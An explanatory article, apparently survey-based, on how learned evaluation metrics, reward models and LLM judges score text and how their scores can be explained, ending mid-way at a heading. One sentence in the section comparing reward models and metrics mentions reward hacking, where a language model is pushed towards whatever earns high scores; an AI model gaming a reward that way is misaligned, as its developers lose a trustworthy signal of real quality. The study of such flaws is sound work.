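# Explaining learned evaluation metrics: decision understanding, model understanding and black-box methods

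## What learned evaluation metrics are and what counts as explaining one

A learned evaluation metric is a trained model that takes a text, usually together with its source or a human-written reference, and returns a quality score or a preference between two texts. Researchers use such metrics when human evaluation would be too slow or expensive. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) lists four uses in machine translation: rating a single translation, averaging scores over a test set to compare systems, supplying a training signal to a translation model, and choosing among candidate translations while a system runs. In all four, the score replaces a human judgment, so anyone who relies on it has reason to ask how the metric produced it.

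### Counting words

Older metrics hardly raise that question, because anyone can redo the calculation. BLEU, published in 2002 and for years the default metric in machine translation, counts the n-grams (runs of usually one to four consecutive words) that a translation shares with a reference. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once. The matches are added up over the whole test set and divided by the number of n-grams in the translations. BLEU then takes a geometric mean over the n-gram lengths and penalises very short translations. When a system gets a low score, a researcher can print the n-grams that didn't match.

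Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning, though. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". The sentence "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing, but BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad", which repeats the reference's first two words and is about something else. BLEU also penalizes a long sentence only slightly for swapping cause and effect, because most of the short word sequences stay the same.

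How much this matters depends on the comparison. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, checked automatic metrics against human judgments on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When one system was an improved version of the other, a gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with the human ranking about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, the same gain agreed about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

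BLEU has nevertheless stayed in use. Leiter and colleagues suggest several reasons: reviewers do not insist on anything better, authors can copy old BLEU figures into new tables, the newer metrics cost more to run, and people distrust models whose workings they cannot see. Explanation could help only with the distrust, and Leiter and colleagues did not measure how much that contributes to BLEU's continued use.

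### How the learned metrics arrive at a score

BERTScore keeps the idea of matching words but drops the demand that they be identical. A pretrained language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. For every token in the reference, with embedding $u_i$, the metric finds the most similar token in the candidate text, with embedding $v_j$, and averages these best similarities over the $n$ reference tokens:

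$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \cos(u_i, v_j)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average is the recall. Matching in the other direction gives the precision, and the usual score, F1, combines the two. The learning happened when the language model was trained. Zhang and colleagues used human ratings only to pick which layer of the model to take embeddings from.

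COMET does learn from human ratings. As Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe it, a multilingual model converts the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each, $s$, $h$ and $r$. The metric then joins $h$ and $r$ with their element-wise products and absolute differences,

$$[h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|],$$

and passes the result through a small neural network that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the whole model to shrink the squared gap between that number and the rating a person gave. A second version learns from rankings instead, pulling better translations closer to the source and reference than worse ones. On English–German data from 2019, BLEU reached a rank correlation of 0.248 with human preferences and the ranking version of COMET 0.427. Under the formula Rei and colleagues used, that means putting about 62% and 71%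 of translation pairs in the human order. The gain has a price for anyone who wants to read the score, since averaging a sentence into one vector leaves no list of matched words to inspect.

BARTScore relies on a different signal, the probability of generating the text. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, start from the idea that a language model should find a good translation or summary easy to produce from its source. For a text $y$ given another text $x$, the score is a sum of log-probabilities over the tokens of $y$, with equal weights $\omega_t$ in their experiments:

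$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the pretrained model BART. The score is meant to capture different qualities depending on which text is $x$ and which is $y$. Source to output is supposed to reflect factuality and fluency, and output to reference is supposed to reflect coverage. Yuan and colleagues call the source-to-output direction "faithfulness", which is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations discussed below.

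Reward models, the learned metrics whose scores developers use to train or select a language model's outputs, typically learn from pairs. Someone prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ for the same input $x$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, built a translation metric this way, partly because human ratings are so noisy: agreement between annotators on high-quality translation data typically runs from 0.2 to 0.45 on a rank correlation. They added a margin proportional to the gap between the human ratings, and they had to penalise scores outside the range from −3 to 3, because the model otherwise kept inflating them. The pairwise loss depends only on differences, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged.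 Nothing in the preferences themselves fixes a zero point.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. *CE-RM* (2026) describes the common procedure in two steps, in which the model generates an evaluation $e$ of a response and a fixed rule then extracts the score, $s = f_{\text{score}}(e)$. The score is therefore generated text, often surrounded by written reasons. In Tan and Monz's comparison on 2022 translation data, a prompted GPT-4 ordered 89.8% of system pairs correctly, compared with 85.0% for the trained metric MetricX. On individual translations, GPT-4 was less accurate, at 55.6% compared with 58.8% for MetricX. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current judges, but they show that a metric can be good at ranking systems and mediocre at the single scores that people most often want explained.

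### Reward models and metrics do the same job

Researchers developed reward models and evaluation metrics largely separately, and the two groups use different words for similar things. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that both are models that take generated content and return a measure of its quality. To see whether the fields learn from each other, Gehrmann examined the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work in their own area. The pattern held across the years, though the method is crude because it assigns a cited paper to a field by words such as "metric" or "reward" in its title or abstract.

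A small experiment by Gehrmann shows what researchers can miss because of this separation. The developers of RewardBench-M, a multilingual test for reward models, had concluded that difficult translations call for more sophisticated mechanisms, without trying any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 relative of COMET that has 550 million parameters and needs no reference. On the hard English–Chinese pairs, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B, the two best models in the original test. On English–German, it scored 68%, between the two. On translations into English, it did worse than both, scoring 59% on Chinese–English, where GPT-4o reached 77%. Although the results are mixed, this small, three-year-old metric should have been among the baselines.

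Metrics and reward models also differ. A metric usually measures a narrow quality under a fairly fixed definition, while a reward model has to cover many tasks. It may also have to score whether a system rightly refused a request, which depends on the policy of the company that trained the system. Training also pushes a language model towards whatever earns a high score, so flaws in the reward model shape its behaviour, a problem known as reward hacking. Gehrmann therefore recommends that the two fields share methods but stay separate. Metrics and reward models are still similar enough to share explanation techniques. For example, a technique that explains a COMET score by changing the input needs little adaptation to work on a reward model.

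### Why a bare score misleads

People read scores from learned metrics as if they were school marks. A well-known example of the problem comes from *SciGen* (2021), by Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues, a dataset for testing whether models can describe tables from scientific articles. BART with no training on the task produced output that the researchers called nonsensical, yet it scored 0.74 on BERTScore. They cited this as part of their evidence that the metric was unsuitable for evaluating these descriptions.

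Leiter and colleagues object that 0.74 means nothing by itself. Cosine similarity can in principle run from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values bunch together in a narrow band near the top. In the SciGen experiments the best system got only 0.84. Zhang and colleagues had noticed the bunching and proposed a correction. They scored a million pairs of random sentences, averaged the results to get a baseline $b$, and rescaled:

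$$\hat{R}_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{R_{\text{BERT}} - b}{1 - b}$$

The software's documentation, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, gives an English example in which a score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83 for two unrelated sentences. A score of 0.74 would be below that baseline, roughly where nonsense should score. The baseline changes with the language and the underlying model, so the comparison holds only if the SciGen team used the same settings.

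Moosavi and colleagues had a stronger complaint that rescaling does not address. They wrote one correct and one wholly incorrect description of the same table and compared both with the expert's text. The correct one scored 0.86 and the incorrect one 0.87, an order that linear rescaling preserves. So the concern about the 0.74 came from misreading the scale, while the 0.86 and 0.87 point to a real failure of the metric to separate correct from incorrect text. Someone looking at any of these numbers alone could not tell which problem they had.

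Metrics also differ in scale. Kocmi and colleagues estimated how large the score gap between two systems must be before people are likely to agree with the metric's ranking. Agreement of 65% requires a gap of 1.06 BLEU points but only 0.24 CometKiwi points. Rescaling one metric to match the other would not make them equivalent, because they also differ in reliability. A gap of one CometKiwi point corresponds to more than 90% agreement, which BLEU never reaches over the whole dataset. These thresholds apply to averages over a test set and vary somewhat with the data, so they can't be used to interpret the score of a single sentence.

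Even the human ratings that metrics learn from have no common scale. In MQM, annotators mark errors and weight them by severity. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) reports that in the 2022 shared-task data, a perfect translation gets 0 for English–German and 100 for English–Russian, because different companies did most of the annotation.

### Interpretable and explainable

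A reader who knows the metric's range can tell whether 0.74 is high, but not why this particular text received it. Leiter and colleagues call a metric *interpretable* if people can understand it as it stands. A small decision tree is the standard example, since the path through the tree is the reason for the result. They call a metric *explainable* if the metric itself or a separate explainer provides explanations that make its decision process or output clearer to a certain audience.

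BLEU is nearly interpretable, but COMET and similar metrics are not, so they need a separate explanation. BERTScore falls in between. Its token similarities show which words lowered the score, so Leiter and colleagues class it as explainable by design, but the embeddings used to compute those similarities are as opaque as any others.

Leiter and colleagues deliberately define "explainable" broadly. Their definition covers accounts of a single score (decision understanding) and of a metric's general behaviour (model understanding). It also covers explanations of the output alone, which may point out what is wrong with a translation but reveal nothing about how the metric works. They include these because several shared tasks had already studied them and users can benefit from them. The drawback is that the same term now covers explaining a metric and explaining only the output, which are very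 different achievements.

### Faithful and plausible

Two further terms keep them apart. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the score. It is *plausible* if it convinces its audience, which in practice means that it agrees with human judgment. Leiter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a translation from English into German:

- The source is "Things became complicated".
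- The translation is "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert".
- The metric's score is 0.8.

The German translation wrongly uses "bekamen", which looks like "became" but means "received". The right word is "wurden". Suppose two explanations come with the score. According to the first, the translation uses "bekamen" instead of "wurden", but a reader can still guess the meaning, so 0.8 is fair. According to the second, the score is 0.8 because the words "Die Dinge" have eight letters.

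Any translator would choose the first explanation, but it claims both that "bekamen" is an error and that this error brought the score to 0.8. A German speaker can confirm the first claim, but knowing German doesn't help to check the second, which is about the metric. Suppose one metric deducts points for mistranslated words and another counts the letters in the first two words and divides by ten. Both return 0.8 here, and either explanation could be given for either metric, so the wording doesn't show which metric produced the score. The absurd explanation is faithful if the score came from the letter-counting metric.

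Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the text of the explanation. One could correct "bekamen" to "wurden" and score the sentence again. The first metric should then give more than 0.8, while the letter counter's score should not change. Replacing "Die Dinge" with "Die Sachen", which also means "the things", would raise the letter counter's score to 0.9 but should barely change the first metric's. Even these results would not prove the first explanation, because a metric that merely penalised unusual German, without using the English source, could also give the version with "wurden" a higher score.

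Faithfulness is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. Leiter and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish it completely, since that would mean explaining the full workings of a neural network in terms people can follow. How much faithfulness a person needs depends on their purpose. A translator who wants to fix the sentence can use the first explanation whatever the metric did internally, provided that the score is right and the explanation holds up to an expert. Someone looking for faults in the metric needs at least some faithfulness. Plausibility can do harm in this case, because the sensible explanation would persuade the developer of the letter counter that the metric works.

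## Explaining a decision, explaining a model, and the access each needs

Both explanations of the 0.8 concern a single score. Even a faithful one doesn't show how the metric would score the next translation. A developer deciding whether to trust the metric wants to know something broader, such as whether it generally lowers the score for mistranslated verbs. In the literature, *decision understanding* means explaining why a model gave a particular output for a particular input, and *model understanding* means explaining general properties of the model that influence its outputs across inputs.

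### Where the two terms come from

Leiter and colleagues draw this pair of terms from research into visual interfaces. In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (2019), Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues designed a tool that lets a person and a summarisation model work on the same summary. To place it among existing tools, they asked how closely each tool's interface connects to the model, who uses the tool, and whether it serves to understand the model or its decisions. They defined tools for model understanding as those that work through the model's "features and parameters", and tools for decision understanding as those that deal with individual outputs on specific inputs. Both categories also included tools for *shaping*, which let people change the model or redirect an output.

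Leiter and colleagues left out shaping and kept decision understanding nearly as it was. They redefined model understanding as the explanation of "general properties of a model that steer its decisions", without mentioning parameters. Their example is a finding that a metric always returns a score of 1 under certain conditions. Anyone who can run the metric often enough could gather evidence for that without access to its internals. The new definition therefore covers studies that the older one seems to exclude, such as tests that alter a text and measure how the score changes, or regressions that relate scores to measurable qualities of sentences. It also makes the place of some 2019 tools doubtful. Gehrmann and colleagues list TensorBoard under model understanding, but it mainly tracks training progress, and training curves are not properties that steer a model's decisions.

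The change is smaller than the wording suggests, though, because the 2019 table already had tools in both columns that need no access to the model's internals. Under model understanding, it lists Prospector, which varies the value of an input feature and shows how the prediction changes. Under decision understanding, it lists LIME and Prediction Difference, which alter or hide parts of the input. Prospector may even fit the older definition as written, since "features" can mean features of the input.

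The word "steer" remains awkward because a test can reveal a general fact about a metric, such as that its score stays the same when someone changes a number in the translation, without locating the cause inside the metric. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the survey, called it arguable whether such tests produce explanations at all.

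### Local and global

Most of the explainability literature uses the terms *local* and *global* explanations, which Leiter and colleagues treat as other names for decision and model understanding. They cite four earlier works for this, but those works do not all define the distinction in the same way. For example, they would differ on whether the finding that a metric ignores wrong numbers counts as global.

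Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish global from local interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Global interpretability means knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a bank turned down a particular loan application. They hypothesize that people need global knowledge for science or for detecting bias, and local knowledge for justifying a decision.

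Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, use a much stricter definition, under which a model is globally interpretable only if a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. Knowing that a metric ignores numbers falls far short of this, and it is hard to see how any neural metric could meet it. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes another category in their scheme, black-box inspection, which means producing a visual representation of how a model works. A plot of a metric's scores against the number of wrong digits would fit better in that category.

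In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) classified 46 of 50 papers as local and 4 as global. The imbalance did not surprise them, because their survey covered explanations that justify predictions and excluded work on understanding a model's behaviour in general. The finding about numbers would belong to the excluded work, so their count cannot be used to estimate how much work of that kind exists.

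In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) mainly distinguishes instead between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) places global interpretability under transparency and local interpretability under post-hoc explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes transparency as being about how a model functions internally and post-hoc interpretation as being about how it behaves. The two divisions don't match exactly, because the finding about numbers is global in covering many inputs but post-hoc in coming from watching behaviour. Lipton also notes that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute.

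The broad definition of model understanding is therefore closest to Doshi-Velez and Kim's. A true general statement about a metric can count as model understanding under the broad definition, even if it leaves most of the metric unexplained.

A correct explanation of one decision may also fail to hold for the model as a whole. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) examines this for sufficient subsets, which are sets of input features that determine the output regardless of the other features. Suppose a metric accepts a translation if it passes at least two of three checks, for numbers, names and negation. When a translation passes all three, any two are enough to explain the acceptance, so the decision has three minimal explanations. But no pair is enough for every translation. If a translation gets the numbers right and the names wrong, the outcome depends on the negation check. A global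 explanation therefore needs all three checks. The paper proves that the minimal global explanation of this kind is unique, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many minimal explanations. It also shows that, for linear models, the smallest global set is computationally harder to find than the smallest local one.

### How much of the metric a method can see

Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the metric they need, and Leiter and colleagues arrange them on this basis. Black-box methods need the least, since they use only inputs and outputs. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if the numerical representation of the input changed slightly. Some use attention weights, which determine how much the network uses each token when processing another, and some use embeddings. Metrics that are explainable by design are at the other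 end of the scale. They supply details along with the score, as BERTScore does with its token similarities.

"Explainable by design" describes where a metric's explanation comes from, and people without access to the model's internals can often read that explanation. Leiter and colleagues describe these metrics as requiring access to the full model, but their examples include prompts that make GPT-4 list the errors in a translation, after which a formula computes the score from the list. A user receives that list as ordinary output, without seeing GPT-4's internals.

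What a researcher can do in practice still depends on access. Researchers who use an LLM judge through a company's servers usually can't read its gradients or activations. Leiter and colleagues also warn that a provider could change or withdraw such a model at any time, so a finding about its behaviour may hold only for the version the researcher tested.

More access does not guarantee a more faithful explanation, and Leiter and colleagues state this for every level of the scale. In 2020, Danilevsky and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much attention explains.

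It is therefore a mistake to contrast black-box methods with model understanding. "Black-box" describes what a method uses, and "model understanding" describes what the researcher wants to find out. All four combinations exist in the survey by Leiter and colleagues:

- LIME scores many versions of a text with different words missing and fits a simple model to the results. The weights of that model estimate how much each word mattered to this one score.
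- Treviso and colleagues took attention weights from inside a metric and used them to mark the words behind a score.
- Sai and colleagues wrote templates for changing texts, for example by adding a negation, and compared the change in the metric's score with the change that people thought appropriate.
- Opitz and Frank, working on sentence similarity, retrained sentence embeddings so that different parts correspond to different aspects of meaning. They could then see how much each aspect contributes to similarity scores.

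| | Inputs and outputs only | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision understanding | LIME | Attention weights (Treviso and colleagues) |
| Model understanding | Perturbation templates (Sai and colleagues) | Decomposed embeddings (Opitz and Frank) |

Others had separated the two questions before. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) groups methods by the question they address, such as what the model has learned, and then splits each group into methods for one type of model and methods for any model. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) also classifies methods separately by scope and access, and adds a third classification by whether the explanation arises during the prediction or afterwards. Danilevsky and colleagues had combined this last distinction with scope. Of their 50 papers, 35 offered local explanations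 that arise during the prediction and 11 offered local explanations that come afterwards. For global explanations, the figures were 1 and 3.

### The research on translation metrics, sorted both ways

To find studies that explain machine translation metrics, Leiter and colleagues started with 11 seed papers. They collected the papers that cite these, then the papers that cite those, which gave 383. A keyword filter reduced these to 177, and after reading them, they kept 12 that explained a neural translation metric or its outputs. They later added newer publications and related work from other sources, so the survey describes 37 papers, at least 25 of which came from outside the original systematic search.

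The survey sorts them into a grid. The columns show the access that a method needs, and the rows show five types of explanation, ordered from decision understanding to model understanding. The translation "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" can illustrate each type:

- Quality aspects are separate scores for qualities such as fluency and adequacy. The translation might get 1 for fluency and 0.7 for adequacy.
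- Feature importance gives each word a number for its contribution to the score, so that "bekamen" stands out.
- Fine-grained errors mark "bekamen" and name the problem, here a wrong word sense.
- Perturbation robustness describes whether the metric generally lowers its score when someone changes a number or the word order.
- Linguistic properties describe how far the metric's scores generally depend on things such as shared words or shared meaning.

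Quality aspects, feature importance and fine-grained errors explain single scores. The other two types describe the metric as a whole.

Many cells of the grid are empty. Researchers had tried feature importance at every level of access, but the other types of explanation relied mostly on black-box methods or on metrics that are explainable by design. Leiter and colleagues suspect two causes. Gradients, attention weights and embeddings often correspond one-to-one to input words, so word scores are the obvious thing to derive from them. Shared tasks (competitions where several teams work on the same problem) had also drawn many people to feature importance. To fill the gaps, they suggest deriving a separate fluency score from the translation's embeddings, or studying how the embedding space affects scores in general.

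An empty cell is weak evidence that nobody has done the work, because much of the collection came from outside the systematic search. The number of papers in a row also doesn't measure how active that area is. Leiter and colleagues included only selected examples for quality aspects, and for feature importance they left out the many word-level metrics that nobody had explicitly used to explain a sentence score.

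The 2022 version by Leiter and colleagues has a simpler table, which labels each work as local or global and as model-agnostic or model-specific. The only two global works in it are both model-agnostic, so someone learning the field from this table could easily conclude that model understanding and black-box testing are the same thing.

The table also classes adversarial attacks, which are small changes meant to make a model fail, as local. The 2024 grid places work by Chen and Eger that uses such attacks under perturbation robustness, which falls under model understanding. In both cases the researcher changes a text and scores it again, but the claims differ. A single successful attack shows how the metric treated one text, while a failure rate over thousands of texts supports a claim about the metric.

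### Four goals and the faithfulness they require

Leiter and colleagues distinguish four goals for explaining metrics. Developers want to diagnose and improve a metric, and many groups, including regulators and people whose texts a metric has graded, may want to check it for social bias. Explanations for these two goals must be faithful to some extent, because both goals concern what the metric does. The other two goals are making metrics more accessible to users and helping annotators label errors. Leiter and colleagues regard faithfulness as desirable but unnecessary for these two.

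As with the translator who wants to fix "bekamen", it is enough that the score is right and the explanation holds up to an expert. But checking either condition takes expert judgment, which language learners and some other intended users don't have. A learner who sees a highlighted word cannot tell whether the metric is right this time, and can at best rely on how often the metric and its explanations agreed with experts in tests. Leiter and colleagues therefore ask for such tests and for warnings that explanations may be wrong. They call it unethical to use plausible explanations to win trust for a weak metric. Annotators are safer because they can check every mark, although they may still overlook errors the metric didn't mark. As of 2024, Leiter and colleagues knew of no work that had used explanations of metrics to help annotators.

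The goals do not correspond neatly to local and global explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim link bias detection to global knowledge, but the 2024 survey gives a local example, in which importance scores show that a metric gives male names more weight than female names in the same scenario. One such sentence is a reason to investigate, but claiming that the metric is biased requires many. In the survey's only study on social bias, Sun and colleagues tested metrics more broadly by scoring pairs of sentences with opposite stereotypes against a neutral reference and checking whether both versions got the same score.

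*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) links an explanation's scope to who needs it. Customers and physicians need local explanations because they deal with individual cases, while society as a whole has more use for global ones. Developers may want either, depending on whether they are investigating an odd case or improving a component. A developer diagnosing a metric may well need both, starting with one strange score and then running a broader test to see how common the problem is.

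### Between one decision and the whole model

Some explanations concern more than one input but less than the whole model. The 2022 survey reports that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recognised a middle scope for groups of examples, such as all the false positives of one class or a cluster of inputs that share some features. For a translation metric, the group might be all translations with a wrong date. Their 2021 survey, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, uses the term "model understanding" differently, to mean how well people understand a model after seeing explanations. In this sense, a correct explanation of a metric could produce no model understanding if nobody can follow it.

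Researchers can also combine many local explanations into a global one. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) gives the example of a classifier for dogs and cats. An attention heatmap for one photograph is local, but heatmaps from a whole dataset may form clusters of ears and tails, which indicate what the classifier attends to in general. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* mentions averaging a causal effect over a dataset. But simple averages can mislead. If a word raises the score in half of the sentences and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, its average effect is zero even though it changes the score of every sentence.

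*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate system for explaining LLM judges that classify text as harmful or harmless. It begins with local explanations. For each possible verdict, a language model proposes reasons, LIME finds the words that mattered to the judge, and another language model discards reasons that these words do not support. One judge wrongly flagged as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The explanation listed beheading and distressing imagery as reasons for the verdict, and the culinary context and genuine inquiry as reasons against it.

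The second stage, called GloVE, groups similar reasons from many such explanations. A language model proposes a common label for each group, and a separate program checks which of the reasons actually imply the label before merging them. The result is a set of rules of the form "harmful if $u$, despite $v$". To see how well the rules $R$ represent the judge $M$, Gajcin and colleagues measured how often the two agree over a set $I$ of texts:

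$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_i) = R(x_i)\big]$$

For the judge Granite Guardian, GloVE's fidelity ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 on seven datasets. An older method, which builds a decision tree from important words, matched GloVE on one dataset and did worse on the other six. GloVE did less well for LlamaGuard, where its fidelity ranged from 0.57 to 0.97 and beat the older method's on only one dataset. However, its F1 score, which penalises rules that miss texts the judge flagged, was well above the older method's on three datasets.

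High fidelity means only that a substitute model's verdicts match the judge's. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that any substitute model may reach the same outputs by a completely different mechanism. Some of the datasets are also easy to match. SimpleSafetyTests consists of harmful prompts, so a rule that flags everything would agree with a competent judge most of the time.

Gajcin et al. asked 18 colleagues to predict a judge's verdict on 10 prompts after seeing an explanation. Participants who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw the older method's explanations were right 58% of the time, which is not a significant difference in such a small group. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either method helped. GloVE is global in scope and uses only the judge's outputs, so it is a clear case of black-box model understanding.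 It also shows that rules can match a judge's verdicts well without making them predictable to a reader.

A few methods belong under both headings without any such conversion. Leiter and colleagues list the work of Kaster and colleagues and that of Opitz and Frank under both quality aspects and linguistic properties. Kaster and colleagues measure properties such as how many words a translation shares with the reference, then estimate how strongly a metric depends on them. The measurements for one sentence can help explain its score, while the estimated dependence describes the metric. The 2022 survey notes that the templates by Sai and colleagues could also explain individual scores. In such cases, it makes more sense to classify each result than the method.

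### Keeping or rejecting the distinction

Recent taxonomies have mostly kept the distinction under the names local and global. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) groups both under the range of an explanation and mentions attempts to link them. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) lists LIME as local but SHAP, another method for measuring the importance of features, as both local and global. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) limits itself to explanations that are "post-hoc, model-agnostic, and local", so it specifies scope and access separately. It also separates two goals, explaining the model's reasoning and informing people about the task. For a metric, these correspond to explaining the score and explaining what is wrong with the translation.

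Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) had made the most direct criticism earlier, in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. Their team included Sebastian Gehrmann, first author of the 2019 paper that had sorted tools by this distinction. They judge an explanation by what a person comes to believe about the system and whether further observations contradict that belief. People generalise even from an explanation of a single decision. A reader who learns that "bekamen" lowered the score will probably expect the metric to penalise other mistranslated verbs too. Jacovi and colleagues therefore consider "decision-level" a potentially misleading label.

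They object to "model-level" because it covers explanations of two different things. Some studies explain the model as the product of its training, for example by describing what individual components do, with an implied comparison to a different model that training might have produced. Other studies explain a pattern in the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as good results that depend on a misleading shortcut in the data, by comparison with the same model on inputs where the shortcut doesn't work. For a translation metric, a study of what its attention heads do explains the model itself, while a count of how often it misses wrong numbers concerns its behaviour.

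This second objection is a good reason to say which kind of model understanding a study offers. The first objection is less of a problem if the labels describe the evidence rather than what readers conclude from it. An explanation of one score is evidence only about that score. A reader who expects the metric to treat other verbs the same way has a hypothesis, which they can test by running the metric on more sentences.

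## Word-importance scores compared with human error marks

In much of the research on explaining single scores, researchers take a metric that returns only one number for a sentence and calculate how much each word contributed to that number. They check whether the words that lowered the score are the ones people marked as errors. For "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", a good result would attribute much more of the reduction in score to "bekamen" than to the other three words.

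*Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras, 2021) gives two reasons for this design. People judge a translation largely by its errors, so a metric that predicts their ratings well probably relies on errors too. If it does, an explanation of its score should show where they are. Marking errors word by word also takes bilingual experts a long time, and a metric trained only on sentence ratings might locate errors without that work. Most of the early studies were on quality estimation, in which a metric compares a translation with its source and needs no reference translation.

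### Computing the importance of a word

LIME, the black-box method that scores copies of a text with different words missing, fits a linear model to the results. Copies close to the original count for more, and a list of ones and zeros, $z$, records which words a copy still contains:

$$f(x_z) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the importance of word $i$. A high score means a good translation, so a word that makes the translation worse should get a negative weight. Researchers therefore flip the signs before comparing the weights with error marks.

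SHAP also hides words, but it divides up the score using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. If $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are visible, word $i$ in a text of $n$ words gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

SHAP calculates a word's contribution by adding it to every combination of the other words and taking a weighted average of the changes in score. Suppose a metric gives "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" 0.8 and, for simplicity, SHAP hides only the last two words. The score is 0.7 without "bekamen", 0.3 without "kompliziert" and 0.4 without either. Adding "bekamen" lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.3 when "kompliziert" is hidden and raises it from 0.7 to 0.8 when "kompliziert" is present, so its contribution is the average of these changes, 0. Adding "kompliziert" raises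 the score by 0.3 when "bekamen" is hidden and by 0.5 when it is present, so its contribution is 0.4. The two contributions add up to 0.4, the difference between the full score and the score with both words hidden.

The exact SHAP calculation for $k$ tokens takes $2^k$ operations (*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, 2025). That is over a million for a 20-token sentence, so SHAP usually uses a sample of the token combinations.

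Integrated gradients requires access to the metric's internals. A plain gradient reflects only a tiny change in the input, so it can mislead when an effect has levelled off. Suppose a feature lowers the score by one point for each unit, up to a maximum of one point. At a value of 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature has cost the text a full point. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. In the notation of *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), the formula is

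$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad A(t) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} IG_{t,h}.$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, and $A(t)$ is the sum of the results over the $H$ numbers that represent token $t$. In the example, the gradient is −1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, −0.5, by the distance of 2 gives −1, the correct change in the output.

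The baseline is a weak point because text has no obvious equivalent of the black picture that researchers use for images. Fomicheva and colleagues chose all zeros for simplicity and expected a better choice to improve the results. They also applied the method to the network's hidden layers rather than to the input embeddings, because identifying a mistranslation requires context, which the network adds only in the hidden layers.

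Attention weights offer a fourth route. In each attention head, the network updates its representation of token $i$ with a weighted sum of value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. A large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing to the sum. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a length of 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, therefore multiplied the weights by the lengths and averaged over the tokens that receive the information:

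$$a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert_2$$

This number has no sign. A high value means that a lot of information flows from the word, but that information could raise or lower the score.

### Measuring the agreement

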